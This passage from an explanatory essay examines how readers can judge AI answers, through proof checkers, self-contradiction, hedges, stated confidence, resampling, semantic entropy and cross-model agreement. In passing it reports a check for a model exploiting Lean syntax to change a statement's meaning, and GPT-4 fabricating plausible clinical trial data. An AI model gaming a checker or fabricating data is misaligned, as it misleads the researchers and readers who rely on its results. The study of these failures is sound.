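| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

More than one input gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Checking the table takes only arithmetic with fractions. Checking the determinant takes more algebra because it combines nine rates of change, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short computer program that verifies the counterexample.

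The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He also thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map. A determinant for polynomials of this size could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to cancel out. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

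Tao's two remarks address different questions. The unlikely cancellation suggests that finding the map took more than trial and error, but a reader doesn't need that evidence to accept that the conjecture is false. The three inputs would share an output even if someone had found the formulas by typing at random.

The counterexample also needed no supporting prose. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from Alpöge's announcement on the social network X. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note that the AI gave no explanation. They explain why certain combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not why those combinations have the numbers in front of them that they do.

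Tao later gave a more geometric explanation, based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and a typical cubic has three linear factors. Any one of the three could have been the linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic, so three inputs can lead to the same output.

Around the same time, a blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude said the premise was not quite right and that the problem remained open. The reply was polite and clear, but it was wrong, presumably because Claude's training data predated the counterexample. A reader who also had the formulas could settle the matter using the fractions in the table.

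### Proof checkers

Most theorems have no certificate this short. A proof may need a hundred pages, and a referee can miss a gap on any of them. A proof checker such as Lean reduces that risk. A person or a language model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, so persuasive wording can't get a faulty step accepted.

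Writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean is often much harder than writing one in English. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 found the right answer to 74% of research-level questions but could produce a Lean proof for only 17% of a separate set of research results. Some of those results would have required thousands of lines of code to prove.

The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified Alpöge's map with another proof checker, Isabelle. Before relying on the result, a reader has to look at their definitions, such as that of a "polynomially invertible" map. One definition requires the determinant to equal the same nonzero number everywhere.

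Ramos and colleagues included the second requirement. Without it, a map that turns every input into (0, 0, 0) would count as a counterexample, because its determinant is zero everywhere and it can't be reversed. Isabelle would accept a correct proof of this, but the proof would have no bearing on the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos and colleagues also proved that their formal determinant uses the ordinary rates of change from calculus.

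Comparing a formal statement with the original is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, but someone still has to do it. For the Lean test in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a language model translated the results into formal statements, and a human expert checked each translation. A program also checked that the model being tested had not exploited Lean's syntax to change what a statement meant.

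People can fall behind on this comparison when models produce proofs in bulk. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

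### Why the argument works here

Franklin's argument from the results themselves works for an answer with a valid certificate, because no malfunction could produce a valid certificate for a false answer. If 8,633 were prime, for example, no malfunction could produce two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. The reader therefore doesn't need to know how language models go wrong, whereas Galileo's contemporaries did need to know how telescopes go wrong. The only remaining risk is that the reader multiplied incorrectly, and repeating the multiplication makes that very unlikely.

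The number of earlier failures also makes no difference here, although it did with coherent drafts. A program could discard a million wrong pairs of factors, and the pair that passed would still be right. Selective reporting does distort people's idea of how often models succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They chose 68 open problems in advance, gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each problem and required proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. That low rate is a reason to expect failure on the next problem, but it doesn't cast doubt on the proofs that Lean accepted.

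A check shows that an answer is right only if every wrong answer would fail it. The invented figures for Callisto's orbit satisfy Kepler's third law, but so do infinitely many other false pairs of distance and period. Multiplying 89 by 97, by contrast, tests the answer directly.

For many everyday questions, a reader cannot verify the answer from the text alone. A model can give a painter's date of birth and support it with a careful argument from letters and exhibition records, but the reader has to search an archive to find out whether the letters exist.

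## Which features of a single answer do carry information?

A reader who cannot verify an answer can still find some evidence in it. A contradiction shows that something in the answer is false, and an expression of doubt is weak evidence of an error. Some kinds of claim are also wrong more often than others. Any of these signs is less useful if training or a prompt could remove it without fixing the errors. Wen and colleagues studied training that did this by making a model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

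### Self-contradiction

*Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) reports that a language model, asked which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig, named the Oder and added in the same sentence that "the Oder River does not flow through Braunschweig". A reader can reject this answer without looking at a map because it contradicts itself.

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) reports self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote in short encyclopedic descriptions. This figure doesn't measure how often an answer contradicts itself on the page, because the researchers compared each sentence with another that they had the model write on the same point. In one description, ChatGPT wrote that a computer scientist was born in 1955, and its second attempt gave 1960. Someone reading the original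 description would have seen only the first date. The correct year was 1957, so both were wrong, as were both sentences in 63% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs.

Those contradictions were much rarer, even in 2023. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) examined 800 responses from real conversations of that year and found 251 faulty ones. Only nine of these conflicted with their context, for example through inconsistent steps in a calculation, so a reader who rejected only those nine would still have accepted the other 242.

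Newer models contradict themselves even less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, gave 25 models 2,415 questions about images, chosen because they tend to provoke badly formed responses. One language model judged whether each final answer was correct, and another looked for contradictions. These are some of the results with step-by-step reasoning switched on:

| Model | Wrong answers | Self-contradictory answers |
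|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 76.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.1% | 0.1% |

From the smallest to the largest Qwen model, errors fell by 60% and contradictions by more than 99%. GPT-5.5 gave about 606 wrong answers, and rejecting every self-contradictory answer would have removed at most three of them. The contradiction percentages are rough because people confirmed only about 54% of the contradictions that the judging model flagged in a separate set of responses.

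Longer texts leave more room for contradictions. In *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 with reasoning produced 0.09 consistency errors per story of about 9,000 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 0.37. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. At GPT-5's rate, a 300-word text would have about a 1 in 300 chance of containing a consistency error, though the rate may differ for answers to factual questions.

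A reader will therefore rarely find a contradiction in a current model's answer, and not finding one is almost no evidence that the answer is true. Contradictions are more useful when a model shows its intermediate checks. *VERDI* (2026) studied GPT-4.1-mini as a judge of other texts and found that when the model made a factual error, its reasoning often contradicted its verdict. A score that used these mismatches had an AUROC of 0.825 to 0.915 on the three criteria that required checking facts against documents.

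A deliberate effort would probably remove contradictions, although one attempt had mixed results. Wang and colleagues applied a small penalty for them while training two small models. The contradiction rate fell from 13.0% to 11.0% in one model but rose from 9.7% to 10.9% in the other. The Qwen results suggest that ordinary progress removes contradictions much faster than errors.

### Hedges

Phrases such as "I think" and "it might be" may also indicate whether an answer is true. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often five freely downloadable models hedged without being asked to. They posed 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

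About 25% of the wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11% of the right ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. About 44% of all the answers the models attempted were wrong, compared with 64% of the hedged answers and 40% of the unhedged ones. Using hedges to distinguish wrong answers from right ones gave an AUROC of only 0.56, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

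When a question lacked the key detail, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Otherwise they answered as if the question were complete, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 27% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge, compared with 22% of the wrong answers to complete questions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Models in everyday use may hedge more than this, because the researchers asked for concise answers and used the lowest reasoning settings. Hedges can also be hard to recognise. The two people who rated the answers agreed only moderately at first, and had to reread the definitions and rate the answers again.

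The strength of the wording matters too. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), two models wrote part of each answer as a claim about what they knew, separate from what a document stated. The claims were true this often:

| Wording | Share of Qwen's claims | True | Share of Llama's claims | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 24% | 80% | 42% | 71% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 5% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
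| "Not sure", "possibly" | 4% | 28% | 10% | 30% |
| None of these | 68% | 59% | 29% | 61% |

When the models expressed confidence or doubt, their wording was a fair guide to whether a claim was true. But two thirds of Qwen's claims had no such wording, and these were true about as often as its claims overall (62%).

A false statement without a hedge gives the reader no such sign. "The painter was born on 14 March 1871" reads the same whether the date is right or wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* about confabulations, their term for errors that persist however the question is phrased.

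Hedges are also easy to remove. A user who asks for an answer without qualifications may get the same errors in firmer language. A developer could instead train a model to hedge every answer, which would make the hedges uninformative.

### Confidence as a number

Users can also ask a model for the probability that its answer is right, and the best models' numbers do carry information. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) is too pessimistic about these models. It argues that the stated probability is just more generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often people are right when they express it.

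In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and collected a confidence rating from 0 to 100 for each answer. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average was higher in applied and professional subjects (0.75) than in formal reasoning (0.66).

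The study's first version contained an artifact. The program that extracted the confidence values entered 50 whenever it could not find one, which happened in 980 of the 1,500 responses from GPT-oss-120B. Cacioli reported an AUROC of 0.530 for the model and described its confidence as anomalous. Without the placeholder values, the AUROC was 0.800.

A newer model can have a higher AUROC without being less confident in its errors. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model corrected most of the older one's confident mistakes. On 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was still 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 was less confident in its errors than Opus 4.1. When it repeated the older model's confident errors, average confidence fell from 89% to 81%, which is still high for wrong answers.

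Another test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the Brier score, where a lower average is better. For each answer, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average scores of 15 models, both 0.103 (lower is better). A person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer. It did better because it stated higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

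Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. A score worse than this doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, because a model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.24. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

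Stated confidence did worse in other tests. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), only one of five models gave confidence values that separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than chance. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One of its models, the small Gemma-3-4B, was right only 16% of the time. A reader would need test results for the particular model, and preferably the particular subject, to know how often its answers are right when it states 90% confidence.

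Developers can change a model's stated confidence without changing its answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models represent the accuracy of their answers and the confidence they state in nearly unrelated ways. The researchers raised or lowered a model's stated confidence by altering its internal activity. They used this method to make stated confidence more accurate, but it could also make a model sound surer of its mistakes.

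### Kinds of claim

Models are more likely to be wrong on some topics than others, however they word their answers. Sadi and colleagues found that the models they tested got 57% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34% of general ones, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, whose questions about misconceptions are meant to mislead, so the need for specialist knowledge may not explain the whole gap. In the 2023 conversations that Ren and colleagues studied, 60% of responses about mathematics and numbers were faulty, compared with 31% overall.

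*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) also reports errors in exact figures. Of the 59 errors that experts confirmed in answers about treating heart disease, 42% concerned numerical thresholds and only 10% were fabricated attributions. Thresholds may account for so many of the errors because cardiology guidelines are full of them. If 42% of all the claims were thresholds, they would be no more likely to be wrong than the other claims.

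Rarity matters for the birthdays of little-known people and should matter for medical codes too, but *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. This is weaker evidence against an effect of rarity than it seems, because the study counted concepts in hospital discharge summaries rather than in the models' training text. A disease can also be common while its catalogue number rarely appears in print.

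References are risky because several details must all be right. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) classified the references it could not verify by how closely they matched real publications. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases, 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, and 58% matched so closely that they were probably real papers. A false reference therefore often looks like a genuine one, and some references that fail an automatic check are genuine.

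*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. Experts who tested the system rarely noticed faulty citation details. One noticed them by chance, after seeing mistakes in their own name.

Quotations are risky for a similar reason, because a single changed word makes them inaccurate. ConfidenceBench includes questions about exact wording, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these.

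The higher risk is a base rate for the topic, so it doesn't show which answers on that topic are false. A minor painter's date of birth is more likely to be wrong whatever date the model gives, so "14 March 1871" is no more suspect than "2 June 1869" would have been. Base rates are most useful for deciding what to check in an answer that mixes several kinds of claim. A reader with five minutes should probably look up the reference before the painter's nationality.

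Rewording cannot remove this kind of risk, because it comes from the question and from what the model has learned. Better training or a web search can lower it by making the answers more accurate. A model could also make a less exact claim, such as "in the 1870s", which is less likely to be false but less informative.

### Early and late claims

Errors can cluster towards the end of a long answer. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that they were concentrated in the last part of long summaries. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) found that three older models, when describing photographs, mentioned more non-existent objects towards the end of their descriptions.

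*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers three possible reasons. An early error may lead to others, a model may handle the text less well as it grows, or it may run out of facts it has learned well and use doubtful ones. The system that invented page 13 also made an error that spread. It read "BVI" as "boundary value problem" instead of blade-vortex interaction, a source of helicopter noise, and went on to explain the wrong kind of sound source.

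The pattern depends on the task. In the stories Li and colleagues studied, consistency errors tended to appear near the middle. Position is therefore a weak reason to distrust a sentence, and it could fail as a guide if a prompt changed the order of the facts. Asking for a shorter answer might remove errors along with the late claims, if the model leaves out the facts it has learned least well.

### Token probabilities

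Some providers let programmers see the probability that a model gave each token, or piece of text, in its answer. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a common summary of these probabilities, the average of their logarithms. This average is the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, so it has the same weakness as perplexity when applied to a whole text. Suppose 99 tokens in a 100-token answer have a probability of 0.98 each, and the last one, an invented year, has 0.05. The average corresponds to a typical probability of 0.95 per token, compared with 0.98 if the year had also had a probability of 0.98. An unusual but accurate adjective with a probability of 0.05 would lower the average just as much.

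The probability of the year alone would be more informative, but it still measures how likely a token is to come next. A model that has learned a fact may split its probability among several ways of expressing it, such as "14 March" and "March 14". A false answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, may also get a high probability because many texts contain it or because it fits a familiar pattern.

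A token's probability also depends on the tokens before it. Once a model has written the wrong first name for a painter, the matching surname may be almost certain to follow. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) therefore separates the first token of a false passage from the ones that depend on it. Reasoning can have the same effect, because a model that has worked out a wrong result will repeat it with high probability. In the study of automated judges, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities stayed close to their maximum when it made factual errors.

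Probabilities are a better guide to whether an answer is right when the possible answers are fixed in advance, because the wording then no longer matters. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six programs that assign a probability to each option. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 on about 1,270 questions. However, high probabilities were more reliable in some programs than in others. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, JEV 1.13 was wrong 1.7% of the time and Solar Decide 10.8%.

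Most readers never see token probabilities. Moslonka and Garnier (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, note that providers typically show only the few most probable candidates for each token. They built a hallucination detector that needs only about ten candidates per token. For some models, such as GPT-5.4-mini in the *VERDI* study, no probabilities were available.

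Training can also distort these numbers, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback does. If a developer rewarded a model for concentrating its probability on one answer, the model's mistakes could look as certain as its correct answers.

### Invented data

A large set of invented numbers can contain patterns that can't be seen in any single number. In November 2023, Italian researchers showed that GPT-4 could fabricate clinical trial data to support a false conclusion, Pesquisa FAPESP reported. The data looked plausible, but a closer look could show they were fake. One clue, according to AIPressRoom, was that too many of the invented patients had ages ending in 7 or 8.

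About 20% of real ages should end in 7 or 8. In a trial with 300 patients, that would be about 60. If 90 did, the excess would be more than four standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce. This test needs a lot of data. If an answer mentions only two ages, both would end in 7 or 8 about 4% of the time by chance, so that pattern would be a poor reason to suspect fabrication.

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) then tested whether better instructions could remove such clues. They had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for invented studies of eye treatments, checked these for suspicious patterns, and wrote detailed instructions for avoiding those patterns. They then had a customised version of the model produce 12 more.

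The first 12 datasets failed 103 of 304 checks, or 34%. Some patients had names that did not match their recorded sex, and some first appointments fell on weekends. Measurements that should have been related were almost uncorrelated. The refined datasets failed 14 of 304 checks, or 5%, and four of the 12 passed as authentic. Taloni and colleagues still found suspicious distributions or other problems in the other eight.

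An earlier paper, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, which shares an author with the second study, argued that producing a credible dataset was much harder than a news report on the first study had suggested. The second study's results partly support this, since most of the refined datasets still had flaws even though experts had listed the checks the data needed to pass. But a forger needs only one dataset that passes, and newer models may follow such instructions better than GPT-4o did in 2024.

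### How the features compare

Of these features, the kind of claim is the hardest to disguise, because the reader can judge it from the question.

| Feature | What it suggests | Strength | Where it fails | Would it survive an attempt to remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Something in the answer is false | Conclusive if genuine | About 0.1% of GPT-5.5's answers had one, while 25% were wrong | Probably not |
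| Hedge | The answer is more likely to be false | Likelihood ratio about 2.2; AUROC 0.56 | Three quarters of wrong answers had none | No; a prompt can forbid hedges |
| Low stated confidence | The answer is more likely to be false | AUROC 0.50 to 0.81, depending on the model | Many models are very confident in their errors | No; developers can change the number alone |
| Specialist topic or exact detail | A higher base rate of error | 57% of specialist answers wrong, 34% of general ones | Cannot show which of two dates is right | Yes, unless the answers become more accurate or vaguer |
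| Late position | A higher risk in some long texts | Varies with the task | Errors in stories cluster near the middle | Doubtful; a prompt can change the order |
| Low token probability | The model had likely alternatives | AUROC 0.78 to 0.90 with fixed options; much weaker for whole texts | Misconceptions and repeated errors can be highly probable | Doubtful; training can distort it and providers can hide it |
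| Statistical traces | Someone or something invented the data | 34% of checks failed | Needs many numbers | Mostly not; 5% failed after better instructions |

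## Does it help to ask the model again?

Asking a model the same question several times, called resampling, can expose a guess, because guesses tend to vary. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates. The differences made it obvious that the model was guessing, which no one could have told from a single answer. Resampling works badly on errors that a model repeats every time, and these tend to make up a larger share of errors in larger models.

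### Why guesses vary

A model picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable piece, so asking again normally produces the same text.

If a model learned a fact well from its training text, it gives most of the probability to answers that state that fact. Otherwise it spreads the probability over many plausible answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, and the model will probably pick a wrong one.

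If a model has learned someone's birthday and gives the right date 90% of the time, two separate answers will match at least 81% of the time. If it hasn't learned it and picks evenly among 365 dates, two answers will match only once in 365 attempts. A match is therefore about 300 times as likely if the model has learned the date than if it is guessing. But guesses are rarely spread so evenly. If the model gives one particular wrong date half the time, two answers will match at least 25% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 3. If it gives the same wrong date every time, a match is no evidence that the date is right.

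In a new conversation, a model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with, so getting the same date again is stronger evidence than agreement within one answer. The samples are still not independent the way Lewis's witnesses are. Resampling is like questioning one witness repeatedly and wiping the witness's memory each time. It can expose an invented story, because the details would change, but not an honest mistake that the witness would repeat.

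### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues were among the first to turn this idea into a general test for false statements. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, then checked all 1,908 sentences by hand and found only 27% accurate. For each passage, GPT-3 wrote 20 more on the same subject at a high temperature. In the most successful version of the test, ChatGPT judged whether each of the 20 supported a given sentence from the original. The researchers treated a sentence as more likely to be false when more of the 20 passages failed to support it.

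This version scored 93 at finding inaccurate sentences, on a scale where random guessing would score 73 and a perfect detector 100. The best detector based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 88. Using four extra passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation between whole-passage scores and human ratings only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

Some of the test was easy because GPT-3 had invented certain passages from beginning to end. Manakul and colleagues left those out and looked only for sentences that were entirely false. Comparing the sentences with extra samples from the model then scored 53, while random guessing scored 30. Comparing them with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article scored 65, so the extra samples were a useful but weaker substitute for a reference text.

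### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word by word exaggerates how much they differ. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer to a question about France's capital. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other, which a language model can judge. The paper then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

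If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group, and ln is the natural logarithm, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version also uses the probabilities the model gave to each answer, and the two perform about equally well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when a painter was born. Nine answers mean 1871 and one means 1874. The entropy is

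−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325

If the ten answers instead name five different years, twice each, the entropy is

−5 × (0.2 × ln 0.2) = ln 5 = 1.609

The value ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ. A high value is a sign that the model is guessing, but the number doesn't depend on which group is right. In the first case, the painter could have been born in 1874.

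Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from that period, using questions on trivia, biology, general knowledge and arithmetic, with ten samples per question. It had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers. Entropy without the grouping scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

One of their questions was about the function of a protein called STARD10. One of Llama 2's answers was that it blocks a particular signalling pathway. Other answers were that it organises the cell's skeleton, limits the exchange of genes between chromosomes, or regulates the breakdown of fats. The protein carries fats, so only the last answer came close. All four were fluent and technical, and a reader who saw only one and couldn't check the biology would have had little reason to doubt it.

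The grouping can go wrong. For a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

Long answers are harder to compare, because a second biography may describe a person's family where the first described a career. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers had a program split the text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. A reader can do something similar by hand, asking about an important date or name in a few new conversations.

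Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for false answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random choices a model makes as it writes. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with mistakes a model makes consistently, for instance because its training text contained a common misconception.

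### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They asked each model a question once at temperature zero and 15 more times with some randomness. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a self-consistent error. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

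Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROCs for self-consistent errors were only 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores almost follow from the definition of a self-consistent error. When every sample gives the same answer, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can have lower entropy. Some right answers will have higher entropy, because the model occasionally gives a wrong answer when asked again.

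The exact counts depend on the settings. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, and at a higher one some of the repeated errors would probably have varied. The trend still matters to anyone who relies on resampling, as an invented example can show. A model answers 1,000 questions, and 90% of its right answers come out the same in every sample. Its successor corrects two thirds of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones:

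| | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 840 |
| Errors that vary | 210 | 70 |
| Errors that repeat | 90 | 90 |
| Right among all answers | 70% | 84% |
| Right among answers that never change | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Right among answers that change | 25% | 55% |

With the first model, a right answer is three times as likely as a wrong one to stay the same when the question is repeated, a likelihood ratio of 3. With the successor, the ratio is only 1.6, because more than half of its errors also never change. A changed answer is still a useful warning, since it lowers the probability that an answer is right from 84% to 55%.

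Other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they didn't fail completely. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. On questions from a dataset it had not been trained on, its AUROCs for self-consistent errors were 0.69 to 0.79. Adding a second classifier, which used a different model's internal activity as that model processed the same answer, raised them to between 0.79 and 0.88.

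The researchers tried a second model because different models rarely made the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made such an error. This suggests asking a different company's model instead of asking the same one again.

### Asking a different model

A second model is a better witness than a second sample, but it isn't an independent one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards:

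| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models get the same question wrong. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions, and an answer they shared would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose that both are wrong on 12% of the questions because some questions are hard for every model, and that they pick the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. An answer they share is then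 right 91% of the time. Agreement still helps, but shared answers are wrong more than four times as often as they would be if the errors were independent.

Mistakes in the answer keys may have inflated the measured overlap. When a key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to make the same error, and this will happen most often with the most accurate models. The same doubt applies to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of these, all 37 chose the same option. Either a common misconception or a wrong key could explain that.

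The 60% overlap on HELM is compatible with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found because the two percentages are shares of different sets of questions. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen repeated an error, including those that Llama got right, whereas the 60% is a share of only the questions that both models got wrong. If Llama had been wrong on 16% of the questions on which Qwen repeated an error, and had given the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the result would also have been 9.6%. Tan and colleagues also used questions without fixed options, which have more possible wrong answers, so two models are less likely to match by chance.

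*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares a majority vote among different models with a vote among the same number of samples from one model. It recommends using different models and argues that their vote can outperform programs trained to grade reasoning step by step. In its analysis, this depends above all on the models' errors not being strongly correlated.

Asking a second model to check the first one's answer has the same problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. When the judge and the model it was judging had made the same mistake, the judge marked it as correct.

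### Rephrasing the question

Changing the wording of a question can produce a right answer where repeating it would not. Hazel Kim and colleagues used this to sort wrong answers in October 2026. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions without access to documents. When a model got a question wrong, they looked at its answers to as many as 30 rephrasings, with different instructions and different amounts of randomness. They then put each error into one of three classes:

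- A recoverable error is one for which at least one version of the question gets the right answer. The researchers call it a semantic illusion, after an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, although they know it was Noah.
- In a case of expressed uncertainty, no version gets the right answer, but the model admits doubt at least once.
- A persistent error is one for which no version gets either the right answer or an admission of doubt. The researchers reserve "confabulation" for this class, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

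About ten rephrasings were enough to classify most errors reliably as persistent or recoverable. More rephrasings can move an error from persistent to recoverable but never the reverse, so the count of persistent errors is an upper limit.

Calling an error "recoverable" also overstates how easily a reader could correct it by asking again. For a typical recoverable error, Gemma answered only 17% of the rephrasings correctly, and Llama 13%. Rewording the question once would usually give another wrong answer, and so would taking a majority vote over many rewordings.

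The researchers sorted the errors twice. The second time, they added an instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers, including SelfCheckGPT, and gave these only the original question. Seven of the detectors rely on some estimate of the model's uncertainty. The table gives each class as a share of all wrong answers and, in brackets, how many of its members those seven missed on average:

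| Class of wrong answer | Without the "I don't know" instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | 62% (missed 35.6%) | 64% (missed 35.9%) |
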